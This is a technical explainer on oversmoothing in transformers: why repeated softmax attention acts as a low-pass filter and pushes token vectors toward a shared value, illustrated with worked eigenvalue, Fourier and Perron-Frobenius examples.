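# Self-attention as a low-pass filter: why repeated attention makes token representations alike

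## Softmax attention and the layer it sits in

Self-attention moves information between the parts of an input in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models and many image-recognition systems. It replaces the vector for each part with a weighted average of the vectors for all the parts. An average lies within the range of the numbers that go into it, so repeated averaging tends to remove the differences between the parts and keep only what they have in common. In signal processing, a low-pass filter suppresses rapid variation and lets slow variation through. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to self-attention in a strict sense, meaning that after enough repeated averaging, the rest of the signal becomes negligible relative to its constant component.

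### Tokens and their vectors

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The system first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, using a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared by English and German. A learned table maps each token to a vector of 512 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, because nothing else in the design encodes word order. Vision transformers similarly cut an image into small patches and use a linear map to turn each patch into a vector.

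The token matrix X has these vectors as its rows, with n rows for n tokens and d columns for d features. Each column holds the values of one feature across the sequence. If every column is constant, all the tokens have the same vector.

Each layer takes in an n by d matrix and returns another of the same shape, so engineers can stack any number of layers. The 2017 model used six layers to encode the source sentence and six to generate the translation. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) puts the depth of frontier models on the order of a hundred layers.

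Inside a layer, multiplying X by a matrix from the left mixes tokens with one another, while multiplying from the right changes each token's features independently, as Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) point out in *Attention is not all you need*.

### One attention head

A head is a single unit of attention. It has three matrices of learned weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and works in four steps.

1. The head multiplies X by W_Q and by W_K. Every token now has two new vectors, a query and a key.
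2. For each pair of tokens i and j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by √d. This gives a score, which can be any real number.
3. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. The weights form the attention matrix A, in which row i says how much token i takes from each token.
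4. The head multiplies X by W_V, which gives every token a value vector. The new vector for token i is the average of all the value vectors, with the weights in row i of A.

In symbols:

A = softmax( XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ / √d ),  output = AXW_V

The notation follows Wang and colleagues. Vaswani and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the key length, and the keys in their model had length 64. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which hampers training. Training fixes the three weight matrices, but the network computes A afresh from X for every input and in every layer.

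The low-pass argument rests on two facts about A. Every entry is positive, because e raised to any real power is positive, and every row sums to 1, because the softmax divides by the row's total. A matrix is called row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and its rows each sum to 1. *Temporal Operator Attention* (2026) stresses that attention matrices have this property whatever the input and the query and key weights, so training cannot remove it. In practice, a computer can round a sufficiently small entry to zero, but Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, never came across a zero entry in the models they tested.

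Because the weights must add up to 1, a head returns an average even when no token holds anything relevant. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about networks for molecules, where most pairs of atoms have little to do with each other.

In a small example of this averaging, three tokens have one feature each, with values 0, 1 and 2, and all three weight matrices are the number 1. The score for a pair of tokens is then the product of their values.

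| Old value | Scores | Weights (row of A) | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 1.85 |

The first pass narrows the range of the values from 0–2 to 1–1.85. A second pass, with A recomputed from the new values, gives 1.59, 1.64 and 1.66.

Whatever the scores, each new value stays within the range of the old ones. If every value in the average equaled the smallest one, the average would also equal it, because the weights sum to 1. Restoring the true values can only raise the average. The same reasoning with the largest value gives the upper limit. Because every weight is positive, each average includes both the smallest and the largest values, so it lies strictly between them unless all the old values are equal. With many features, the argument holds for each column separately.

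The guarantee covers only the averaging, not the value weights. If W_V were 3 instead of 1, the first pass would give 3, 4.73 and 5.55, which are further apart than the inputs were. Liu and colleagues write that mixing can only reduce spread, which is true of the distance between the largest and smallest values but not of the variance. For example, if four tokens have the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, and two of them attend almost entirely to the first token while the other two attend almost entirely to the second, the result is close to 1, 1, 0 and 0, which has a larger variance.

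### The rest of the layer

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own weights, then joins their outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, partly to counteract the loss of "effective resolution" that averaging causes. For each head, the value weights and that head's share of the output projection combine into a single d by d matrix, the value-output matrix H. The head contributes AXH to the layer, where A acts across tokens and H acts on features.

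The residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so with one head the attention step returns X + AXH. Each token's new vector is its old vector plus the weighted average that attention computes.

The feed-forward layer is a small network that applies the same function to each token separately. In the 2017 design, it widens the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero and narrows the vector back to 512. According to Everett, later designs still widen the vector roughly fourfold, but use smoother functions and gates instead of the cut-off at zero.

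Layer normalization shifts and rescales each token's vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. The original transformer normalized after each residual addition. The usual arrangement today normalizes the input of each step instead and leaves the residual path alone:

X′ = X + Attention(Norm(X)),  Y = X′ + FeedForward(Norm(X′))

Of all these parts, only attention carries anything from one token to another.

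Models that generate text also need a causal mask. During training, a token must not draw on later tokens, because the model is learning to predict them. The mask sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. The rows of A still sum to 1, but A is no longer positive everywhere. The first token can draw only on itself, so its row is 1 followed by zeros. In the three-token example, one pass with the mask would give 0, 0.73 and 1.85. Most modern language models use this mask, as Lee (2025) notes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*.

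### Eigenvalues in plain words

A square matrix turns one column of numbers into another, usually with a different pattern. An eigenvector is a column, not all zeros, in which the matrix multiplies every entry by the same number, called the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 1 leaves the column unchanged, an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves every entry, and a negative eigenvalue flips the signs.

The column of all ones is an eigenvector of any attention matrix A, with eigenvalue 1, because each row of A sums to 1 and a weighted average of equal numbers is that same number. The matrix in the table has two more eigenvalues, about 0.38 and 0.06. The column (1, 0.23, −0.09) is an eigenvector for the first of these, and A turns it into (0.38, 0.09, −0.03).

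Eigenvalues make it easy to follow what happens when A is applied repeatedly. Any column of three numbers is a sum of multiples of these three eigenvectors, and applying the same A ten times multiplies each piece by the tenth power of its eigenvalue. The constant piece, with eigenvalue 1, keeps its size. The piece with eigenvalue 0.38 shrinks to about 0.00006 of its original size, and the remaining piece shrinks far more. The second eigenvalue, meaning the largest in absolute value after 1, therefore determines how fast differences fade under a fixed A.

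### Where the question came from

Researchers first worried about repeated averaging in graph neural networks, which process items (nodes) joined by links, such as papers that cite each other. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that the basic step of a graph convolutional network is a form of smoothing, which blends each node's features with those of its neighbours. A little smoothing helps classification because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. On the Cora citation network, a one-layer classifier scored 53% without smoothing and 71% with it, and a two-layer classifier with smoothing scored 80%.

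Li and colleagues ran untrained networks of one to five layers on a graph of a karate club whose 34 members formed two groups. Two layers separated the groups fairly well, but with three or more the groups were no longer clearly separated. They also proved that repeating the plain averaging step indefinitely gives every node in a connected part of the graph the same value. They called this problem over-smoothing.

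That proof covered only the smoothing. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, also included the learned weights and the nonlinear steps between layers. They measured how far a network's output is from a set of outputs that reveal nothing about a node except which connected part of the graph it belongs to and how many links it has. Each layer multiplies this distance by at most sλ, where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the graph and s is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector. The theorem guarantees collapse only when sλ is below 1, so it does not cover weights with a larger s, just as the three-token guarantee did not cover a large W_V.

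Lee describes a transformer layer as a graph network in which every token is a node linked to every other. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same description, and its definition of oversmoothing applies directly to transformers. Oversmoothing means that a measure of the difference between nodes, which is zero only when they all have the same vector, tends to zero as depth grows.

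In *DeepViT*, released in early 2021, Zhou, Kang and colleagues trained vision transformers of 12 to 32 layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The 24-layer model did better than the 32-layer one, where more than 90% of the attention patterns after the 17th layer closely resembled those of nearby layers. Dovonon and colleagues cite this as an early observation of oversmoothing in transformers, but *DeepViT* compared attention patterns across layers, not tokens with one another.

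Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, measured how alike tokens were by averaging the absolute value of cosine similarity over all pairs of patches. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average rose with depth and passed 0.7 after the last layer of a 24-layer version of the model DeiT-Base. A convolutional network, an older type of image model, showed no obvious rise. The 24-layer and 12-layer versions of DeiT-Base both classified 82.1% of images correctly. The similarity may explain why the extra layers did not improve accuracy, but these two measurements cannot establish that. Some similarity between tokens seems to be normal, since *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) reports that token vectors in trained transformers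 tend to have positive cosine similarity across layers.

Dong and colleagues proved that if a network has only attention layers, with no residual connections or feed-forward layers, and its weights are not too large, its token vectors converge to the same vector extremely fast as depth grows. They then asked why transformers work at all, a question Dovonon and colleagues were still asking in 2024. A language model predicts the next token from the final vector at each position, so if those vectors were all the same, it would make the same prediction everywhere in a text. Models around a hundred layers deep do not do this.

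## Splitting a token sequence into its mean and its differences

Each column of the token matrix X is the sum of two parts, the average over all tokens and each token's difference from that average. Attention affects the two parts differently, and papers on the subject usually describe them using Fourier analysis.

### The Fourier transform of one feature

A column of X can be treated as a signal, with token positions in place of moments in time. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a signal of n values as a sum of waves, where the wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the sequence. With the tokens numbered from 0 to n − 1, the amount of frequency k in a signal x is

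x̂ₖ = (1/√n) Σₘ xₘ e^(−2πikm/n)

Here i is the square root of −1, and the exponential combines a cosine and a sine. Multiplying each wave by its amount and adding the results gives x back, so the transform loses no information. Wang et al. and Dovonon et al. both omit the division by n from the printed exponent, which would make every exponential equal to 1 if taken literally, but their results are those of the standard transform.

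At frequency zero the exponent is 0 and every factor is 1, so x̂₀ is the sum of the values divided by √n. The matching wave is flat, with height 1/√n. Their product is the mean of the signal, repeated n times. If **1** is the column of n ones and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every column unchanged, then

shared component = (1/n)**11**ᵀx,  token differences = (I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ)x

Take four tokens with the values 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their mean is 3, and the transform splits the signal like this:

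(6, 3, 2, 1) = (3, 3, 3, 3) + (2, 1, −2, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1)

The first piece is the shared component. The second completes one cycle over the four tokens, and the third flips sign at every token. The second and third add up to the token differences, (3, 0, −1, −2). The papers call the shared component the direct-current or DC component, after electric current that does not alternate, and the differences the high-frequency component. The name "high-frequency" is misleading because this component includes even the slowest wave.

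The two parts are at right angles, so their sums of squares, 36 for the shared component and 14 for the differences, add up to the original values' sum of squares, 50. If we measure a column's size by the square root of its sum of squares, the differences are 0.62 times as large as the shared component.

A matrix with d features splits in the same way, one column at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that computing the split doesn't require a Fourier transform, only averaging each column and subtracting that average from each of its entries. They add that the zero-frequency part is the same whether the tokens form a line, as in text, or a grid, as in an image.

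### Low-pass as a statement about the limit

Wang and colleagues define a low-pass filter by what is left after many applications. Let f be a map that takes n values to n values, and let fᵗ(z) be the result of applying it t times to a starting signal z. The map is a low-pass filter if, for every z,

(size of the differences in fᵗ(z)) / (size of the shared component in fᵗ(z)) → 0 as t → ∞

Every softmax matrix provably meets this definition, but the definition does not restrict any single step. For example, two tokens could have the values 5 and −7, with an attention matrix whose rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6).

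| Applications | Values | Mean | Distance from mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, −7 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.6, −2.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.64, −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.26, 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The first application doubles the ratio, because the mean shrinks faster than the differences. After that the ratio falls towards zero. The definition also doesn't limit how many layers it takes for the ratio to get close to zero, so it includes filters that take ten thousand layers as well as those that take three.

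The words "for every z" are slightly too strong, but the definition works with "for almost every z". The same matrix multiplies (1, −2) by 0.4, giving (0.4, −0.8), so the ratio stays at 3 however many times we apply it. This requires an exact cancellation, which almost any small change to the starting values breaks.

Engineers usually also expect a low-pass filter to preserve slow waves better than fast ones, but the definition doesn't require this. Suppose each of four tokens gives a weight of 0.45 to itself, 0.45 to the token two places away and 0.05 to each of the other two. This filter turns (6, 3, 2, 1) into (3.8, 2.2, 3.8, 2.2). One step removes the slow wave, while the fastest wave keeps 80% of its height. Repeated use still leaves only the mean, so the filter is low-pass under the definition.

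*An Attentive Inductive Bias for Sequential Recommendation beyond the Self-Attention* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2023) counts a band of the lowest frequencies as low, not just frequency zero. Its models recommend products from a customer's earlier choices, so low frequencies represent lasting tastes and high ones represent sudden new interests. Its limit theorem follows from that of Wang and colleagues, because moving some frequencies from the numerator of the ratio to the denominator can only make it smaller.

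### What the Fourier transform contributes

The proof by Wang and colleagues uses only the mean of the token sequence and the remainder, never an individual frequency above zero, so subtracting the mean could replace the Fourier transform throughout.

Swapping the middle two tokens of the example gives (6, 2, 3, 1). The mean is still 3 and the squares of the differences still add up to 14, but the slow wave's share of that 14 falls from 10 to 5 and the fast wave's rises from 4 to 9. Apart from the position vectors and any mask, attention ignores the order of its inputs, so the individual frequencies partly reflect how someone numbered the tokens. They can still be informative where neighbouring tokens are related, as neighbouring patches of an image are.

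The Fourier transform fully describes a filter only when the weight between two tokens depends only on the distance from one to the other, counted around a ring. The matrix is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. *Fast Spectral Ranking for Similarity Search* (2017) gives the standard reason: a circulant matrix is a combination of repeated shifts, and the Fourier waves are eigenvectors of a shift. The matrix therefore multiplies each wave by its own number without mixing the waves, as in the four-token filter above. Attention weights depend on content, so A is rarely circulant.

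For any other A, the frequencies mix. If F is the matrix of the Fourier transform, the response of A is

Λ = FAF⁻¹

The entry of Λ in row k and column l is the amount of frequency l that A converts into frequency k. For the two-token matrix in the table, the rows of Λ are (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.4). The 0.2 means that A adds 0.2 times the difference to the mean, which is how the mean went from −1 to −1 + 0.2 × 6 = 0.2. The 0 means that the mean adds nothing to the difference. This is true for every attention matrix, because each one leaves a constant column unchanged, so the differences after a step depend only on the differences before it. With three or more tokens, the frequencies above zero generally mix with each other as well.

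Wang and colleagues plot the length of each row of Λ for a trained image model to measure how strongly A responds at each frequency. A row's length combines the signal that stays at a frequency with the signal that comes from other frequencies, so it is not a gain in the usual sense. *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2* (2026) applies the same measure to Mamba2, a sequence model that does not use softmax attention.

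Another approach takes the waves from A itself. Graph signal processing derives its waves from the links between items, and *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) describes ordinary signal processing as a special case of it. *Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Network* (2020) uses the eigenvectors of the attention matrix as the waves. A multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, so the components don't mix. *FAiT* (2026), a forecasting model for sets of time series, calls A low-pass on these grounds and uses I − A, which multiplies each eigenvector by 1 − λ, as the matching high-pass filter. The drawback is that "frequency" means something different for every input and layer, because A changes and only the constant column is an eigenvector of all these matrices.

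### Three meanings of "low-pass"

Besides the limit, two other properties go by the name "low-pass" in work on attention.

When Park and Kim (2022) call self-attention a low-pass filter in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, they mean that it reduces fine spatial detail. They arrange the token vectors on the grid of image patches, take a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and compare the strength of the highest frequency with that of frequency zero at each layer. High frequencies are changes from one patch to the next and correspond roughly to texture, while low frequencies correspond to shape. In their measurements, attention usually weakened the high frequencies, though not in the early layers.

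This property concerns a single layer and depends on how the patches are arranged, so a layer can lack it even if its attention matrix is low-pass in the limit. Suppose four tokens in a row have the values 4, 4, 2 and 2. The second and third attend almost entirely to each other, and the outer two almost entirely to themselves. The result is close to 4, 2, 4 and 2, so one step has created fine detail where there was none. Yet the matrix is low-pass in the limit, because all its weights are positive. Park and Kim note that the proof by Wang and colleagues covers the softmax matrix and does not guarantee that a whole attention block behaves like a low-pass filter.

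Marin, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Token Pooling in Vision Transformers*, use the term for smoothing over the space of queries. They hold the keys and values fixed and treat a head's output as a function of the query q. The weight on key k is proportional to e^(βq·k), where β is a positive scale factor. The squared distance between q and k is ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k, so if all queries and keys have the same fixed length, the weight is also proportional to

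e^(−β‖q − k‖²/2)

This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the query. Attention then amounts to placing each value vector at its key's position, blurring the values with the Gaussian, dividing by the total weight, and reading the result at each query. Tokens with similar queries get similar outputs, and a larger β gives a narrower blur.

The smoothing happens in one step and does not depend on token order. It does not imply that tokens with very different queries become alike. Only the keys need a fixed length. The query's length cancels when the softmax divides by the total, but if the keys differ in length, the longer ones get extra weight. Marin and colleagues used ordinary attention without fixed lengths in their main experiments. They cited earlier observations that transformers produce similar tokens anyway, and they merged similar tokens to reduce computation.

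Papers often do not distinguish these meanings. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2025) cites both Wang and colleagues and Park and Kim for the claim that A keeps only the zero-frequency part. It also claims that each attention layer multiplies the differences by some factor below 1. This second claim is about single steps and does not follow from the limit. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) uses the two-dimensional frequencies of image processing. Its claim is about the limit of many layers of pure attention, where only frequency (0,0), the mean over all patches, remains dominant.

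### Measuring how alike tokens are

Dovonon and colleagues collect three measures from earlier work, each looser than the one before.

- The **difference-to-mean ratio** is the size of the token differences divided by the size of the shared component, both taken over the whole matrix. It is 0 only if all the token vectors are equal.
- **Average cosine similarity** is the mean cosine over all pairs of tokens. It can reach 1 even if the vectors differ in length. Wang and colleagues, like Gong and colleagues, average the absolute value instead, which makes opposite vectors count as alike.
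- **Effective rank** estimates how many independent directions the token vectors occupy. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces of rank one, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the sizes of these pieces. If pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in their total, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It is 1 when all the tokens are multiples of one vector, including negative multiples.

If the ratio tends to 0 with depth, the average cosine tends to 1, and if the cosine tends to 1, the effective rank tends to 1. Neither implication works in reverse. Two tokens with two features each are enough to make the measures disagree:

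| Token vectors | Difference-to-mean ratio | Average cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) and (3, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | 0.05 | 0.995 | 1.2 |

The vectors (−1, 0) and (3, 0) have collapsed to rank one, yet by ratio and cosine they are less similar than (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have full rank. The ordering from strict to loose therefore applies to limits, not to measurements of a network of ordinary depth.

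Effective rank can also stay high while the other two measures are close to their limits. Suppose a hundred tokens have a shared component with singular value 1, and their differences are spread evenly over 99 further directions with singular value 0.01 each. The ratio is 0.1 and the average cosine is 0.99, but the effective rank is about 20 because the many small singular values add up.

All three measures ignore overall scale, so multiplying every vector by ten doesn't change them. Many studies of graph networks instead track the absolute size of the differences. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) object in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* that this size can approach zero just because the features shrink, and can stay large while the features grow and line up. They prefer measures based on rank. In one of their toy examples, 49 of 50 points lie along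 a single direction and one does not, and neither a measure of absolute differences nor one based on angles detects the collapse.

A measure that ignores scale can still change when the same vector is added to every token. The last pair in the table is (1, 0) and (0, 1) with 10 added to every entry. The differences between the two tokens are unchanged, but the ratio falls from 1 to 0.05 and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.995. A low ratio therefore means that the differences are small relative to the mean, which can happen even if the network has preserved them.

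## Why one attention matrix, applied again and again, makes all tokens equal

Suppose a network computed its attention matrix A once and reused it in every layer, with no value weights and no other operations between layers. A feature that started as the column z would be Aᵗz after t layers. Real transformers recompute A in every layer, but this simpler case can be solved exactly. The differences between tokens vanish as t grows, whatever the weights in A are. Wang and colleagues prove this in the first theorem of their paper, using a result about positive matrices that is more than a century old.

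### Two tokens

Take again the two-token matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), this time with the values 3 and 0.

| Applications | Values | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.16, 1.68 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.064, 1.872 | 0.192 | 1.968 |
| Limit | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each application multiplies the gap by 0.4. The matrix has two eigenvalues, 1 with the constant eigenvector (1, 1) and 0.4 with the eigenvector (1, −2). The input is a sum of multiples of these:

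(3, 0) = (2, 2) + (1, −2)

A leaves (2, 2) unchanged and multiplies (1, −2) by 0.4 each time it is applied. So after t applications the values are (2, 2) + 0.4ᵗ(1, −2), which tends to (2, 2) as t grows.

The tokens end up at 2, although their initial mean was 1.5. The part that decays to zero, (1, −2), has a mean of −0.5, so the overall mean rises by 0.5 as it disappears. Some of the initial difference between the tokens has become part of their shared value. Wang and colleagues write that deep attention preserves only the direct-current component. The output is indeed constant across tokens, but that constant generally differs from the mean of the input.

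The value 2 is a weighted average of the inputs, 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0. The stationary weights π = (2/3, 1/3) depend only on A, so the same weights give the limit for any other input. For (5, −7), the limit is 10/3 − 7/3 = 1.

### The Perron-Frobenius theorem

Oskar Perron published his results on matrices with only positive entries in 1907, and Georg Frobenius extended them in 1912 to matrices that may contain zeros. Meyer (2000), in *Perron-Frobenius Theory of Nonnegative Matrices*, gives the textbook version that Wang and colleagues cite. For a square matrix with positive entries, let r be the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Then:

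- r is positive and is itself an eigenvalue.
- r is a simple eigenvalue, which means that it occurs only once.
- r has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive.
- Every other eigenvalue is smaller than r in absolute value.

The other eigenvalues can be negative or complex. A complex eigenvalue makes its part of the signal oscillate while it grows or shrinks. The eigenvalue's absolute value determines how fast that part grows or shrinks.

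For an attention matrix, we can see without the theorem that the column of ones is a positive eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and that r is 1 because averaging cannot enlarge the largest entry of a column. As Higham (2021) explains in *What Is the Perron–Frobenius Theorem?*, the theorem adds that the eigenvalue 1 is simple and that all the others are strictly smaller in magnitude. The low-pass result depends on those two facts.

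### The proof

The proof starts from A**1** = **1**, the fact that averaging leaves a constant column unchanged.

Let v be any eigenvector of A, with eigenvalue λ, and let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of Av = λv makes λvᵢ a weighted average of the entries of v. An average cannot exceed the largest entry in absolute value, so |λ| is at most 1. If |λ| is 1, the average is as large in absolute value as vᵢ. Every weight is positive, so any smaller entry or difference in sign would reduce the average's absolute value, and all the entries must therefore be equal. Then v is constant and λ is 1, so every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Meyer's proof for general positive matrices uses the same observation about sums with positive weights.

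An eigenvalue can be repeated even if all its eigenvectors are multiples of one vector. If the eigenvalue 1 were repeated in this way, entries of Aᵗ would grow without limit as t increased. But like A, Aᵗ has non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, so no entry can exceed 1. The eigenvalue 1 is therefore simple.

If A has n independent eigenvectors, every piece of the input except the constant one shrinks to nothing, as in the two-token example. Some matrices have too few eigenvectors for this, so Wang and colleagues use the Jordan form, which exists for every square matrix:

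A = PJP⁻¹,  hence Aᵗ = PJᵗP⁻¹

The matrix J consists of square blocks along its diagonal. Each block has one eigenvalue λ repeated on its diagonal and ones just above it. In the t-th power of a block, the diagonal entries are λᵗ, and the entries m places above the diagonal are

t(t − 1)…(t − m + 1)/m! · λ^(t−m)

When |λ| is below 1, λ^(t−m) shrinks exponentially while the first factor grows only like a power of t, so the product tends to zero. It can rise at first. With λ = 0.9 and m = 1, the entry is t × 0.9^(t−1), which rises to about 3.9 near the tenth application and falls to 0.003 by the hundredth.

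Only the single entry 1 in J survives. Its column in P is **1**, and its row in P⁻¹ is the row of stationary weights πᵀ, which gives

Aᵗ → **1**πᵀ,  Aᵗz → (π·z)**1**

Here π·z is the sum of the products πⱼzⱼ. Every row of the limit is the same, so every token ends up with the same weighted average of the inputs. The weights sum to 1 because each row of Aᵗ does. They also satisfy πᵀA = πᵀ, because applying A once more cannot change the limit. This equation implies that every entry of π is positive.

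The token differences therefore tend to zero, while the mean tends to π·z. Dividing the differences by the mean gives the low-pass ratio of Wang and colleagues, which tends to zero unless π·z is zero.

### Stationary weights as a random walk

A row-stochastic matrix also describes a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are tokens, and the chain moves from token i to token j with probability Aᵢⱼ. The (i, j) entry of Aᵗ is the probability that a chain started at token i is at token j after t moves.

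*Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2023) uses a random walk to explain why tokens become alike. The walker moves from each token to one that it draws on, tracing where the token's content came from. The paper shows that the value of token i after t applications of the attention matrix equals the expected starting value of the token that a walker from i reaches after t moves. After many moves, the probability of finding the walker at each token no longer depends on where it started, so all tokens hold the same average.

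The stationary weight πⱼ is the share of time the walker spends at token j in the long run. In Meyer's example, a mouse moves between the three chambers of a box, leaving through a randomly chosen door every minute. It starts in the first chamber with probability 50% and in each of the others with probability 25%. After three moves the probabilities are about 24%, 38% and 38%, and in the long run they are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, wherever the mouse began.

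Finding π generally means solving πᵀA = πᵀ, but Nguyen and colleagues give a shortcut for the case where the query and key weights are the same. The score of i with j then equals the score of j with i, and πᵢ is proportional to the sum of the exponentiated scores in row i. The three-token example with values 0, 1 and 2 has symmetric scores. Its row sums are 3, 11.1 and 63.0, so π is about (0.04, 0.14, 0.82), and applying that one matrix repeatedly would take all three tokens to 1.78. When the network recomputed A after the first pass, the values after the second pass lay between 1.59 and 1.66. Averages stay within the range of their inputs, so the tokens could no longer reach 1.78. The stationary weights of one layer's matrix therefore do not predict the output of a deep network.

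The stationary weights can still be informative as a description. A token has a large stationary weight if other tokens with large weights attend to it, which is also how Google's PageRank algorithm rates web pages. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, computed the stationary weights of attention heads in trained image models and named them TokenRank. They trained a simple classifier to recognise what was in a picture from maps of these weights alone. With DINOv2, the classifier was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for maps of the total attention that each token receives directly.

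Erel and colleagues also blocked attention to the most influential tokens, a few at a time, and measured how fast image classification got worse. It got worse faster when they chose the tokens by TokenRank than by direct attention. The difference was clear for DINOv2 but slight for ordinary vision transformers. Attention that passes through other tokens therefore seems to add some information about which tokens matter.

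### What the scores change and what they do not

The proof used only the facts that A's entries are positive and its rows sum to 1. Softmax guarantees both for any real scores, so the result holds whatever the token features are, whatever query and key weights the model learned, and however it computes its scores. Wang and colleagues mention dot products, linear combinations and distances as example ways to compute them. Shin and colleagues stress that the result is independent of the queries and keys, and *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* (Wi, Choi and Park, 2025) states it for the softmax of any square matrix.

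Conversely, any positive matrix A whose rows sum to 1 is the softmax of its own logarithms, since exp(log Aᵢⱼ) = Aᵢⱼ and the row totals are already 1. The theorem about softmax attention therefore applies to any averaging with positive weights, and it contains no information about what a trained model has learned.

The scores determine where the tokens end up and how fast they get there. Any positive weights π that sum to 1 can be the stationary weights, because a matrix A whose rows all equal π has them. That matrix makes all the tokens equal in a single application. The matrix with rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.98) has stationary weights (2/3, 1/3), but its second eigenvalue is 0.97, so each application shrinks the difference between the two tokens by only 3%.

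| Rows of A | Second eigenvalue | Applications until the gap is below a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 8 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.02, 0.98) | 0.97 | 227 |

Both matrices, applied repeatedly, take (3, 0) toward (2, 2). With the slower one, about 5% of the gap between the two values would remain after a hundred applications, roughly the depth of a frontier language model. The theorem holds for both matrices, so it cannot by itself show that the tokens of a real model become nearly equal.

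A second eigenvalue close to 1 can indicate that the tokens form groups which attend mostly within themselves, so that a walker rarely leaves a group. Erel and colleagues note that random attention weights tend to give a very small second eigenvalue, and suggest that a larger one indicates a more informative head. They used this idea to outline objects in images with FLUX, an image generator not trained for the task. They averaged the attention maps of its heads, giving more weight to heads with a larger second eigenvalue, and followed the walk for two moves. The method classified 84.1% of pixels correctly, against 83.1% for the best earlier method, but scored slightly lower on a standard measure of overlap, 70.2 against 71.0. If they had followed the walk to its limit, every token would have had the same map, and the maps could not have distinguished objects.

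### Why the zeros matter

If A could contain zeros, the result would fail for some matrices. When each token attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and the tokens never change. When two tokens attend only to each other, they swap values at every application, and the second eigenvalue is −1. Finite scores never produce either matrix exactly, but they can come close. With the rows (0.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.01), the second eigenvalue is −0.98, so the gap between the two tokens changes sign at every application and shrinks by only 2%.

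The causal mask in language models puts exact zeros in A everywhere above the diagonal, so Perron's theorem for positive matrices no longer applies, but the conclusion still holds. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. The first token attends only to itself, so the first diagonal entry is 1. Every later token gives some weight to earlier ones, so the other diagonal entries are below 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged, except that π is now (1, 0, …, 0), so every token tends to the value of the first token.

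In the three-token example with the mask, the diagonal entries are 1, 0.73 and 0.87, and applying the matrix repeatedly makes the values 0, 1 and 2 all converge to 0. In the random walk, the walker can only stay put or move towards the start of the text, and it stays at the first token once it gets there.

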